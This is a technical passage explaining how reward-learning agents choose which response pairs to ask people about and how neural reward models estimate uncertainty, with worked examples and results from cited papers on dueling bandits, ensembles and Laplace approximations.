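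Suppose there are only two options and A has beaten B in six of eight comparisons, too few to rule out either. A draw from Beta(7, 3) favours A 91% of the time. Both picks are A with probability 0.91 × 0.91, or 83%, and both are B just under 1% of the time. The agent asks the person to compare A with B in the remaining 16% of rounds.

Without the first step, the agent could keep picking the wrong option for a long time. Wu and Liu give an example in which one option beats every other 50.1% of the time, and a second loses narrowly to the first but always beats the rest. In a random draw, the second option will usually beat more rivals than the first, so the agent would tend to pick it. Wu and Liu prove that with K options, regret grows at most like K² log T, and that the leading term falls to K log T if one option beats all the others.

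A separate record for every pair is useless when the options are pieces of text that nobody has compared before. Dwaracherla and colleagues therefore use a simpler version that draws whole reward functions. The language model generates N candidate responses. The agent draws a reward function from its posterior and picks the response that scores highest under it, then does the same with a second draw. If both picks are the same, it repeats the second draw, up to 30 times in their experiments, and then picks another response at random. This avoids paying labellers to compare a response with itself. But if the same response scores highest in every draw, the agent picks the second one without regard to its score.

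### An optimistic pair

Upper confidence bounds extend to pairs if the agent puts the bound on a difference in reward. In the linear model with feature vectors φ and posterior covariance Σ, the standard deviation of the difference between two responses is

$$s(y,y') = \sqrt{\big(\phi(y)-\phi(y')\big)^\top \Sigma\, \big(\phi(y)-\phi(y')\big)}$$

Two paraphrases have almost the same features, so the agent's estimate of the difference in their quality has little uncertainty, even if its estimate of each one's quality is very uncertain.

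Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Dueling Bandits*, pick the first response greedily and the second optimistically. With r̂ for the estimated reward and ν for a weight on uncertainty, their rule is

$$y_1 = \arg\max_y \hat r(y), \qquad y_2 = \arg\max_y \big[\hat r(y) + \nu\, s(y, y_1)\big]$$

The second response is the one with the best chance of beating the first under an optimistic estimate. Verma and colleagues estimate the reward with a neural network and prove that regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, under conditions that include an extremely wide network. Their Thompson sampling version draws each response's advantage over the first at random instead of adding a bonus to the estimate.

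Saha and Gopalan (2020), in *Regret Minimization in Stochastic Contextual Dueling Bandits*, choose both responses by the same rule. Their agent keeps every option that could still be the best, meaning that the upper bound on its reward minus a rival's is above zero for every rival. From these, it picks the pair whose difference in reward is most uncertain and asks the person to compare them. With d features and T comparisons, its regret grows roughly like d√T, while no algorithm can do better than √(dT) in general.

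### Infomax

Infomax ignores which responses might be best and looks for disagreement within the posterior. For each pair, the agent calculates the probability that a person prefers the first response under each of many draws z, and it asks about the pair for which this probability varies most:

$$(y_1,y_2) = \arg\max_{y,\,y'} \mathrm{Var}_z\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x, z)\big]$$

Asghari and colleagues show the effect of choosing the pair with the highest variance, using a prompt that asks whether a comment is positive or negative. Among sixteen sampled responses, that pair was "positive" and "Neutral.", while the pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." A person's choice between the latter two would teach the agent nothing about sentiment. Double Thompson sampling can still select such a pair, because two paraphrases of an excellent answer can each rank highest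 in different draws.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, use a different version of infomax, which puts an upper and a lower bound on each response's reward and picks the pair with the widest resulting range of choice probabilities. This version loses the protection against choosing a pair of paraphrases. If two paraphrases each have a reward somewhere between −1 and 1, the bounds allow a difference of 2 in either direction, so the choice probability seems to range from 12% to 88%. In joint draws, the two rewards would always move together and the probability would stay at 50%. Results for "infomax" therefore depend on which version the experimenters used.

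A close relative of infomax maximises information gain about the reward parameters. The two methods usually favour similar questions, and they share a weakness.

### Three responses and four draws

Suppose the agent has three candidate responses, A, B and C, and its posterior consists of four equally likely reward functions. Only differences in reward affect choices, so we can fix A's reward at 2. The agent doesn't know whether B is somewhat better or worse than A. It knows that C is the worst of the three, but not by how much.

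| Draw | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C | P(A beats B) | P(A beats C) | P(B beats C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.2 | −3.0 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.6 | −3.0 | 0.35 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Standard deviation | | | | 0.168 | 0.131 | 0.180 |

Double Thompson sampling picks A under draws 1 and 3 and B under draws 2 and 4. It redraws until the two picks differ, so it almost always selects A and B for comparison. Infomax selects B and C because the column for that pair varies most. The agent therefore uses its question on C, which comes last in every draw.

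The next table compares the three questions on four measures. The last measure is the value of information for a single later decision, in which the agent has to pick one response.

| Question | Standard deviation of choice probability | Information about all the rewards (bits) | Information about B's advantage over A (bits) | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0.168 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.070 |
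| A or C | 0.131 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |
| B or C | 0.180 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0 |

Without asking a person to compare outputs, the agent would choose A, whose expected reward is 2, over B, whose expected reward is 1.9. If a person prefers B to C, B's expected reward rises only to 1.96, and the agent still chooses A. If a person prefers B to A, B's expected reward rises to 2.15, and the agent switches to B. Choosing the question by information gain about all the rewards does even worse than infomax here, because it ranks the only useful comparison, A against B, last.

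The pair an optimistic rule chooses depends on how much weight it gives to uncertainty. Verma and colleagues' rule picks A first and then B, unless that weight is above about 2.2 standard deviations, in which case it picks C instead of B. With a bound of one standard deviation, Saha and Gopalan's agent drops C and asks about A and B. With a bound of two, it keeps C and asks about B and C, because their difference is the most uncertain. A mean and a standard deviation don't show that C never came first in any draw.

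Dwaracherla and colleagues warn about this weakness of infomax. In their experiments, infomax started well and then fell behind double Thompson sampling. But a pair of strong candidates isn't always best for training. Melikidze and colleagues introduce double reversed Thompson sampling, which pairs the best response under one draw with the worst under another, and so would always include C in the example. On language models, policies trained on data from this method were better than those trained on data from double Thompson sampling. The policies learned directly from the chosen and rejected responses, without a separate reward model, so each pair was used both to ask for a person's preference and to train the policy.

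### Asking only about policies that could be best

An agent can keep the efficiency of information gain without wasting questions by asking only those whose answers could change its decision. For example, a robot gathering food for someone can ask how much the person likes a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. Only two routes could be best in the time available. Both collect the cherry and neither reaches the pear, but one collects the apple and the other the corn. Answers about the cherry and the pear can't affect the choice of route, so the robot needs only two questions, one about the apple and one about the corn.

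The example comes from Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, a 2021 paper. Its method keeps a set of candidate policies, each of which is the best policy for one reward function drawn from the posterior. If G(π) is the total reward that policy π would earn, the agent first finds the two candidates whose difference in G is most uncertain, and then the question q whose answer would reveal most about that difference:

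$$(\pi_1,\pi_2) = \arg\max_{\pi,\pi'} H\big(G(\pi)-G(\pi')\big), \qquad q^* = \arg\max_q I\big(G(\pi_1)-G(\pi_2);\ \text{answer to } q\big)$$

Here H is entropy and I is information gain. In the example with three responses, the candidates would be "answer with A" and "answer with B". The question about A and B yields 0.08 bits about the difference between them and the question about B and C yields 0.03, so the agent asks the useful one. The question doesn't have to compare the candidates themselves. It can concern anything that bears on the difference, such as a single food. (Despite the similar name, the method doesn't weigh regret against information as information-directed sampling does.)

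Lindner and colleagues tested the method with simulated answers. In two tasks, a swimming robot and a four-legged one had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal, and the agent could ask for ratings of short clips. The table shows the regret of the final policy after 20 questions.

| Method | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information gain about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
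| Lindner and colleagues' method, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Lindner and colleagues' method, candidates updated once | 7.6 | 12 |

Choosing questions by plain information gain worked no better than choosing them at random. The agent asked about the whole corridor, including stretches that did not affect the choice of policy. Lindner and colleagues' method found much better policies, although its reward model was not necessarily more accurate overall.

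The advantage was smaller in other experiments. When a simulated driver compared whole trajectories, the method only slightly outperformed plain information gain. With neural-network reward models and 1,400 comparisons in each of eight standard movement tasks, it learned faster on average but did worse than choosing questions at random in a few of them. It also takes more computing time, because each candidate policy has to be trained separately. The corridor experiments took about 40 hours, compared with two or three for the simpler methods, and the neural-network version took four times as long as the alternatives. Lindner and colleagues add that a reward model trained to settle one choice of policy may generalise poorly to other environments, which matters for a language model because it has to answer prompts that nobody anticipated.

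### Questions that people can answer

A question can be relevant but too hard for a person to answer. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car that is learning how fast to merge and treats every speed from 20 to 30 mph as equally likely to be right. It could halve the range by asking whether the person prefers 24.9 or 25.1 mph, but a person can't tell those speeds apart, although another machine might be able to.

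In the earlier paper *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) trace such questions to the popular volume removal method, which looks for the question whose answer would eliminate the most hypotheses on average. They prove that showing the same trajectory twice gets the method's highest possible score, because a person picks each copy half the time and the method counts that unpredictable answer as informative. The method had worked in practice only because the software that searched for questions tended to get stuck before finding this useless question.

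Their alternative is information gain about the reward parameters ω. They rewrite it as a difference between two kinds of uncertainty about the answer:

$$I(\omega; \text{answer} \mid Q) = H(\text{answer} \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[H(\text{answer} \mid \omega, Q)\big]$$

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about how the person will answer question Q. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew exactly what the person wanted, which comes from the person's difficulty in choosing. The best question is one whose answer the robot can't predict but the person can give confidently.

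Suppose a robot thinks that someone's ideal speed is either 4 or 6 metres per second, with equal probability, and that the reward falls by 1 for each metre per second away from the ideal. If the robot asks the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1, they pick the better speed 55% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model. The robot's uncertainty about the answer is 1 bit and the person's is 0.993 bits, so the answer gives the robot 0.007 bits of information. If the robot asks about 4 and 6 instead, the person picks the better speed 88% of the time. The robot's uncertainty is again 1 bit, but the person's is 0.527 bits, so the answer gives the robot 0.473 bits, about 66 times as much, although volume removal scores the two questions equally.

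Infomax makes the same subtraction with variances. If p is the choice probability under one draw and p̄ its average over all draws, the variance of the answer is p̄(1 − p̄), and

$$\mathrm{Var}[p] = \bar p(1-\bar p) - \mathbb{E}\big[p(1-p)\big]$$

The last term is the noise in the person's own answers. The original infomax therefore also avoids questions that people can't answer, and its only weakness is that it may select the wrong responses to compare.

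Bıyık and colleagues tested their method on people, with 15 participants for two simulated tasks (driving a car and tossing an object into a basket) and 12 for a real robot arm. In each task, participants answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced them. They rated the information-gain questions as easier in all three tasks. They also reported fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart, and this difference was statistically significant in the two simulations. At the end of each simulated task, they saw one trajectory based on each learned reward function and significantly preferred the one from information gain.

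The study compared the method only with volume removal, which is a weak baseline. In separate simulations, information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random questions did. The method's questions will be easy to answer only if its model of how well people can tell options apart is accurate.

Bıyık and colleagues also have the robot subtract a penalty from each question's information gain and stop when no question's gain exceeds its penalty. They argue that this rule is optimal, but their proof leaves out the robot's option to decide whether to continue after it hears an answer. The earlier assistant is 80% sure which of two plans a person prefers, and the person names the right one 73% of the time. If each question carries a penalty of 0.11 bits, the assistant would stop, because one answer yields only 0.104 bits. If it instead asked once, and asked again only after an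 answer that favored the less likely plan, it would gain 0.160 bits on average for an expected penalty of 0.150 (assuming the person's errors are independent). The rule can therefore stop too early, as can the one-step value of information.

### Choosing the prompt

For a language model, the agent could also choose the prompt. Most work on pair selection chooses prompts at random. Asghari and colleagues go through 200,000 training prompts in random order and request one comparison for each, and Dwaracherla and colleagues sample their prompts uniformly. But some prompts waste a labeller's time whichever responses the agent picks. If all sixteen responses to a factual question give the same correct answer, the agent will learn little from any pair.

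The simplest extension is to score the best pair for each prompt and send people the prompts with the highest scores. Active preference optimization, which Nirjhar Das and colleagues published in 2025, does this by jointly picking the prompt and the two responses whose difference in reward is most uncertain.

This has the same weakness as infomax, on a larger scale. The agent may use up its questions on strange prompts that hardly any user would write, because it is most uncertain about those. It could instead weight each prompt by how often users ask something similar, or count only information that would change the policy's answers to common prompts.

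Choosing prompts also takes more computation, because the agent needs candidate responses before it can score a prompt. At sixteen responses per prompt, a batch of 64 prompts requires 1,024 responses, while picking the best 64 prompts out of 640 requires 10,240, although people still answer only 64 questions. Both Asghari and colleagues and Melikidze and colleagues list prompt selection as future work, so the savings in feedback they report come entirely from choosing better pairs or from training on them more effectively.

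## Estimating uncertainty in a neural reward model

Thompson sampling, infomax and the other rules described so far all start from a posterior, but ordinary training of a large neural network does not produce one. It produces a single set of weights, which gives each response one score and no indication of how strongly the data support it. Even a simple Gaussian posterior over the weights is infeasible, because the covariance matrix for nine billion weights has about 8 × 10¹⁹ entries. Developers therefore use substitutes, most of which supply a collection of plausible reward functions that the agent samples from as if from the posterior.

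### Ensembles

The most common substitute is an ensemble. Developers train several reward models on the same comparisons from different random starting weights, sometimes giving each one a different resampling of the data. Where the members agree, the data have presumably settled the matter. In *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares several of these methods, researchers at ETH Zurich use the average of the K members' scores as the reward estimate and their standard deviation as the uncertainty:

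$$u(x,y)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r_k(x,y)-\bar r(x,y)\big)^2}$$

This formula can overstate uncertainty, because comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Suppose three members score response A at 1, 4 and −2, and response B at 0.5, 3.5 and −2.5. The standard deviation is 3 for each response, yet every member scores A exactly 0.5 higher than B. The ETH researchers add a penalty during training that keeps every member's scores centred on zero. An agent that only compares responses can instead measure the spread of the difference across members.

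Training ten full copies of a large model takes a lot of compute, so the members usually share one pretrained model, called the backbone. It turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers called an embedding, and each member is a small network, or head, that turns the embedding into a reward. Dwaracherla and colleagues used ten heads, each with two hidden layers of 128 units, and found that more heads improved their agent's performance only marginally. Another option, LoRA, takes more compute. It gives each member its own small trainable matrices in the backbone's layers, so the members differ throughout the network.

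Dropout takes even less computation. The network runs several times with a different random part switched off each time, and the variation in its output serves as the uncertainty. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) prove in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that this variation stays the same if every observation in the dataset is repeated many times. A dropout agent that has seen five heads and five tails is therefore as unsure about the coin as one that has seen 5,000 of each. With a uniform prior, the correct standard deviation for the probability of heads falls from 0.14 to 0.005. Osband and colleagues admit that their lemma is somewhat contrived, and later versions of dropout adjust the dropout rate to the data.

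### Adding a fixed random network

Nothing in an ordinary ensemble makes the members disagree where there are no data. If an agent has never received a reward, for example, every member may simply learn to predict zero everywhere, including in situations the agent has never visited. Osband and colleagues fix this with randomised prior functions. They build each member as follows:

1. Generate a random network p and never train it.
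2. Make a slightly altered copy of the data, by adding noise or by resampling.
3. Train a second network f so that the sum f + p fits that copy.
4. Use the sum as the member's prediction.

Where there is training data, f learns to cancel most of p's contribution. Elsewhere, training doesn't make f cancel p, so each ensemble member keeps its own random values.

The earlier linear example shows this exactly. Two weights had independent priors with mean 0 and variance 1, and the agent had tried only the action with features (1, 0), which gave a reward of 1. Suppose one member starts with the random prior weights (−0.6, 1.2) and its noisy copy of the reward is 1.4. Fitting the sum, with the appropriate penalty on the size of f, moves the first weight halfway to the target, to 0.4, and leaves the second at 1.2. Another member, with prior weights (0.8, −0.5) and a noisy reward of 0.6, ends with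 0.7 and −0.5. The two members started 1.4 apart on the first weight and are now 0.3 apart, but they are still 1.7 apart on the second. Over many members, the standard deviations are:

| Method | Tried action (1, 0) | Untried action (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Random priors and noisy data | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Random priors only | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Noisy data only | 0.50 | 0 |

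Without the random priors, the ensemble gives a standard deviation of zero for an action that nobody has tried. The noise matters more as data accumulate. After 99 trials of the first action, the correct standard deviation is 0.10, but an ensemble with random priors and no noise gives 0.01.

Osband and colleagues prove that the method samples from the exact posterior for linear models with normal noise. They have no such proof for neural networks, but they tested the method on a puzzle of size N in which random exploration needs about 2ᴺ attempts. Only the ensemble with prior networks kept solving the puzzle as N increased, and its learning time grew roughly as N³.

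The "prior" here is a convenience and doesn't express anyone's beliefs about human preferences. Its scale determines how uncertain the agent is about unfamiliar responses, and developers tune that scale for performance. Dwaracherla and colleagues tried output scales of 0.1, 1 and 10 and kept whichever worked best for each agent.

### An index as an extra input

An epistemic neural network takes an additional input z, called the epistemic index, which the agent draws at random from a fixed distribution. Each value of z gives its own complete reward function. If the reward for a response varies a lot with z, the agent is uncertain about that reward. An ensemble is the simplest case, where z is the number of the member to use.

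This lets all the selection rules use the same interface. Wherever a rule requires a draw from the posterior, the agent draws a value of z instead.

The index does not have to be a member's number. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* (2023) tests the epinet, a small network that reads the features of a larger one together with a z made of several normally distributed numbers:

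$$r(x,z) = \underbrace{\mu(x)}_{\text{large network}} + \underbrace{g(\phi(x),z)}_{\text{trained epinet}} + \underbrace{p(x,z)}_{\text{fixed prior}}$$

Here φ(x) stands for the features, which don't change when the epinet is trained. One epinet can produce any number of reward functions, and in simulated decision problems it performed as well as large ensembles with orders of magnitude less computation. Its performance was somewhat sensitive to the scale of the fixed prior.

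### Google DeepMind's reward head

Asghari and colleagues combine these ideas in the reward model for their 2026 experiments on a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model. The backbone feeds three kinds of heads:

| Head | Number | Hidden layers | Trained? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 1 | 2 of width 1,024 | Yes, together with the backbone |
| Prior networks | 100 | 2 of width 256 | Never |
| Differential networks | 100 | 2 of width 1,024 | Yes, with the backbone frozen |

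The index z runs from 0 to 100. At z = 0, the model returns the point estimate, which supplies the rewards for training the policy. At any other value, it adds the outputs of the prior and differential networks numbered z to the point estimate. The backbone does most of the computation and has to run only once per response, so the hundred additional reward estimates take little extra computation.

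After each batch of 64 choices, the algorithm first updates the point estimate and the backbone. It then updates each of the 100 differential networks separately on the same choices. Freezing the backbone in this second step keeps the ensemble from changing the features the point estimate depends on. But the backbone changes in the first step, so a prior network's score for a given response can still change even though its weights are fixed.

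Asghari and colleagues say the increase in parameters is well under 5%. The layer widths suggest about 6% if all 200 networks take the full Gemma embedding of 3,584 numbers as input, so the heads may take a smaller input. They do not describe giving each ensemble member its own noisy copy of the data. In the linear example, leaving out the noise made the ensemble too confident about whatever appeared often in its data. It is unclear how far that applies to heads that take one small training step per batch.

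### A bell curve around the best fit

The Laplace approximation needs only one model. It finds the best-fitting weights, then uses the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, to measure how quickly the fit worsens as the weights move away from them. If the fit worsens sharply in some direction, the data have determined the weights well in that direction. The approximate posterior is a normal distribution centred on the best-fitting weights, with covariance H⁻¹.

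Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, apply this only to the last layer of a language-model reward model, which has about 512 weights. Its Hessian has roughly 262,000 entries, so a computer can calculate and invert it exactly. If φ⁺ and φ⁻ are the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses, and λ is the strength of the prior, then

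$$H = \lambda I + \sum p(1-p)\,(\phi^+-\phi^-)(\phi^+-\phi^-)^\top$$

where p is the predicted probability of the choice. The uncertainty in a response's reward is √(φᵀH⁻¹φ), as in the linear bandit.

The factor p(1 − p) measures how informative each comparison was. It is 0.25 when the two responses are equally good and only 0.0066 when their rewards differ by 5. Suppose λ is 1 and the agent has made twelve comparisons, each between responses that differ by 1 in a single feature, the same one every time. The standard deviation of that feature's weight falls from 1 to 0.5 if the responses were nearly equal in reward, but only to 0.96 if their rewards differed by 5.

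The ETH researchers follow earlier work and leave out the factor p(1 − p), because with it they would have to recompute the whole sum whenever the weights changed. The standard deviation is then 0.28 in both cases. Since p(1 − p) is never above 1/4, leaving it out makes every comparison count as at least four times as informative as it was.

The method can also be applied to earlier layers, not just the last. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes earlier work that improved calibration in fine-tuned language models by applying it to LoRA matrices. Either way, the approximation covers only reward functions close to the best fit, and misses very different ones that explain the data equally well.

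### Filtering in a small subspace

In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) keep a posterior over the whole network but let its weights vary in only 200 directions. They first train the network briefly on a small set of comparisons and record the weights along the way. They then use a standard decomposition of that record to find the directions in which the weights moved most. Any point z in the subspace spanned by these directions corresponds to a full set of weights, θ = Az + θ*, where θ* is the endpoint of the initial training and A is a fixed matrix.

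The agent starts with a normal distribution over z and updates it after each answer with an extended Kalman filter. The filter approximates the choice probability with a straight line near the current estimate, which makes Bayes' rule easy to apply. If the agent's belief about the difference in reward between two responses has mean 0 and variance 1, and a person prefers the first, a filter with a noise variance of 0.25 moves the mean to 0.40 and the variance to 0.80. The exact values are 0.41 and 0.83.

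The filter updates on only the latest answer, whereas the competing methods in Zhou and Biyik's tests retrained on all the answers so far. On twelve simulated control tasks with 60 questions each, the filter ran about five times as fast as an ensemble of five networks. It predicted held-out choices at least as well as the four alternatives, although policies trained on the different reward models performed about the same. Randomly chosen directions also worked without initial training, once there were enough of them.

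These reward models were small, mostly with two hidden layers of 64 units, and the preferences in the main tests came from a formula. Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the approach will work for reward models the size of large language models.

### Telling noise from ignorance

An agent might predict a 50% chance that a person will prefer A to B for two reasons. It may know that people are evenly divided, so asking again is pointless. Or it may believe that one response is clearly better without knowing which, so a few answers would settle the question. A single label can't show which belief is correct, because both give the label the same probability.

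Several labels can distinguish between two agents that make the same prediction about a single label. Suppose the first agent is certain that A and B have equal rewards, while the second thinks that A's reward is either 2 higher or 2 lower than B's, with equal probability. Under the Bradley–Terry model, 88% of people prefer A if its reward is 2 higher, and 12% do if it is 2 lower. The table gives each agent's log-loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the labels in the order they arrived, so lower is better.

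| Labels | Certain of an even split | Unsure which is better |
|---|---|---|
| One label, for A | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Two labels, both for A | 1.39 | 0.93 |
| Ten labels, nine for A | 6.93 | 3.96 |
| Ten labels, five for A | 6.93 | 11.27 |

The joint loss penalises false certainty in the third row and false ignorance in the last. To compute it for an epistemic neural network, developers multiply the label probabilities under each value of z and only then average:

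$$P(c_1,\dots,c_\tau)=\mathbb{E}_z\left[\prod_{t=1}^{\tau}P(c_t\mid z)\right]$$

Averaging first would throw away the connection between the labels, and the two agents would look the same again.

Dwaracherla and colleagues trained a point estimate and their ensemble of ten on 40,000 simulated choices each, then ran both tests on them. The two had similar losses on single labels, but the ensemble's joint loss was far lower, so checking only single labels would have missed the ensemble's advantage.

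The answer to one randomly chosen question usually gives almost no information about the answer to another. For their joint test, they therefore drew two questions at random and built each test batch by sampling repeatedly from just those two. This is easy with a simulator that can supply the choice probability for any question, but with real people, a developer would have to pay for several independent answers to the same question.

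The joint test also predicts which agents will make good decisions. *Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks* compared six kinds of network on a simulated bandit problem with 1,000 actions. The quality of their joint predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with performance, compared with −0.01 for single predictions.

### Calibration of reward models

Most published evaluations still use single labels. They usually report expected calibration error, which groups predictions by their predicted probability and measures how far each group's average prediction is from the actual frequency. If a reward model assigns 80% probability to each of a hundred choices and 70 of them are correct, the error for that group is 10 percentage points.

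Reported calibration errors vary widely. In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), the error on the RewardBench test set is 26.7% for a baseline model and between 5.2% and 10.6% for models that predict a probability for each quality grade. *WildReward* (2026) reports 2.76% on a different test set, but its model's confidence is the difference between two scores, rescaled with two constants fitted to half of the test data. This confidence includes no estimate of epistemic uncertainty, so a low calibration error is poor evidence that a reward model can guide exploration.

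*RewardUQ*, a study from ETH, also tests upper and lower bounds on the choice probability. It compares an ensemble of 20 heads, an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, dropout and a last-layer Laplace approximation, using models with between 0.6 and 32 billion parameters. The Laplace approximation did best in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it on one of the three training datasets. The model's size and initialization made more difference than the choice of method.

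The bound test penalises a bound only if the actual frequency falls outside it, so a model that always gave bounds of 0 and 100% would pass. The researchers therefore rank the methods by a second score, which rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones. This score still uses one label per comparison, and the researchers did not test whether a better score leads to better exploration.

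*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) measures a model's accuracy on the half of its predictions with the highest confidence. Using dropout or ensembles to choose that half generally gave higher accuracy than choosing at random, but not consistently across three datasets.

Labels that record only the winner of each comparison can damage calibration. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) points out that training on such labels treats a 51% preference and a 99% preference alike. This is a serious problem when the label is a majority vote, because the model learns that the 51% option always wins. It matters less when each label is one randomly chosen person's answer, since the 51% option then loses almost half the time.

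### Shared blind spots and split opinions

Heads on a shared backbone can disagree about which of two responses is better only if the backbone represents the responses differently. If a correct proof and a subtly wrong one have the same embedding, each of Google DeepMind's 100 ensemble members will score the two proofs equally. The ensemble will then show no uncertainty about which is better, and the agent will have no reason to request feedback on them. The prior networks can't help because they take the same embedding as input. A last-layer Laplace approximation has the same defect.

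*RewardUQ* offers indirect evidence that the deeper layers matter. When all methods started from a general-purpose language model, those with a fixed backbone did worse than the LoRA ensemble and dropout, which both adapt the model's deeper layers. The fixed-backbone methods improved greatly when they started from a model already trained on about 26 million preference pairs. Asghari and colleagues list modelling uncertainty deeper in the network as future work.

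Reward models can also be overconfident about outputs unlike their training data. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) studies process reward models, which estimate how likely a language model is to reach the right answer from a partly finished solution. These reward models consistently overestimated the chance of success, especially when weaker models wrote the solutions or the problems were harder. Further training on calibration largely removed the bias, but simpler corrections did poorly on unfamiliar competition problems. An exploring agent is especially exposed to this error because it deliberately looks for unusual responses.

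An agent makes the opposite mistake if it treats disagreement among people as its own lack of knowledge. Once 50 out of 100 people have preferred A to B, opinion is fairly clearly divided. But an agent that looks for unpredictable answers, as the volume removal method does, will keep asking about this pair. Some reward models make this mistake more likely by predicting a variance for each response. The ETH researchers classify this variance as noise in the judgments, and it does not shrink with more data.

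Whether variation in answers is noise also depends on what the agent knows about the people answering. In Dwaracherla and colleagues' simulator, asking the same question twice gives the same answer about 62% of the time, as it would if answers split 74–26. They think most of this variation comes from differences between people, since one person would rarely change their mind. If so, an agent that knew who was answering could learn to predict much of it, but none of the reward models above is given that information. When Zhou and Biyik trained on labels from a crowd, neither their filter nor the four alternatives predicted the choices well.

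## What breaks when the reward model and the policy are trained separately

In a bandit problem, an agent samples from its posterior or computes an upper quantile, then takes the action with the highest value. A language-model agent can't do this directly because its posterior belongs to the reward model, which only scores text. A separate policy writes the text, and it keeps no record of how uncertain the scores were. The two networks affect each other only through sampled responses and training signals, and each exchange only partly preserves the Bayesian rules.

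### Answers that the policy never writes

Suppose the policy generates the best kind of answer to a certain type of prompt once in a million responses. In a run with 200,000 comparisons, people see 400,000 responses. Even if every prompt is of that type, the chance that the answer appears at least once is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^400,000, or 33%. In the other two-thirds of runs, even a perfect posterior over rewards would not help, because infomax and double Thompson sampling can only choose among responses the policy has already generated. Generating sixteen candidates per prompt raises the chance to 96%, but the answer would still appear only about three times among 3.2 million candidates.

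Some sampling methods give certain responses zero probability. Asghari and colleagues generate candidates with top-5 sampling, which picks each token (a word or part of a word) from the model's five most likely options. A response that needs a token ranked sixth or lower at any point can't appear until training moves that token into the top five.

Yet a well-trained policy might use such a response all the time. Under the usual objective with a KL penalty, the best policy for a reward r is

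$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If one response has a reward 1 higher than all the others and β is 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of writing that response by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. It would therefore write the response about half the time, even if the reference policy writes it only once in 22,000 samples. With β = 0.05, the same is true of a response that the reference policy writes once in 485 million samples. This helps explain why the number of samples that passive exploration needs can grow exponentially with 1/β, a theoretical result that *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) cites from earlier work.

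Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of starting probability directly in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They used reinforcement learning to train several models to produce an exact film quotation, and rewarded only the whole quotation.

| Model | Probability before training | Probability after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |
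| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |

These models differ in other ways, but Clay and colleagues also changed the starting probability within each model. After they suppressed the quotation in Qwen2-7B, the same training left its probability at zero. After they raised the probability to 43% in Qwen3-8B, training increased it to 100%.

The barrier is lower when the reward gives partial credit. When Clay and colleagues trained a model on one competition mathematics problem, its success rate rose from 4% to 10% if only the right answer earned a reward, and to 92% if steps towards the solution also earned credit. A reward model fitted to human choices also gives partial credit, so it could lead a policy towards good answers that the policy doesn't yet write. But Clay and colleagues built their graded reward from the known solution, whereas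 a learned reward model has to score intermediate answers correctly with little evidence about them.

Deliberate search can also help. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) uses a model's internal representations to guide exploration. For most of the models and tasks it tests, this method needs fewer samples than random sampling to reach a correct response.

How much can be learned from each comparison also depends on which policies generate the responses. Some online methods take one response from the current policy and the other from the reference policy. Chen and colleagues warn that the current policy's response will then win almost every time, even when it is far from the best. At a reward gap of 5, underestimating the win rate by one percentage point makes the estimated gap 0.9 too small, while the same error for two equally good responses changes the estimate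 by only 0.04. Their algorithm therefore periodically replaces the weaker policy with a recently trained one.

### One training run for every draw

Thompson sampling draws a reward function from the posterior and takes the action that scores highest under it. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, write out the algorithm for language models and call it "intractable". Nobody can search all possible texts for the highest-scoring one. The closest equivalent is to train a policy on the drawn reward function, which takes a full reinforcement-learning run. Asghari and colleagues collect their 200,000 choices in 3,125 batches, so one new draw per batch would require 3,125 runs, each producing a policy that answers 64 prompts.

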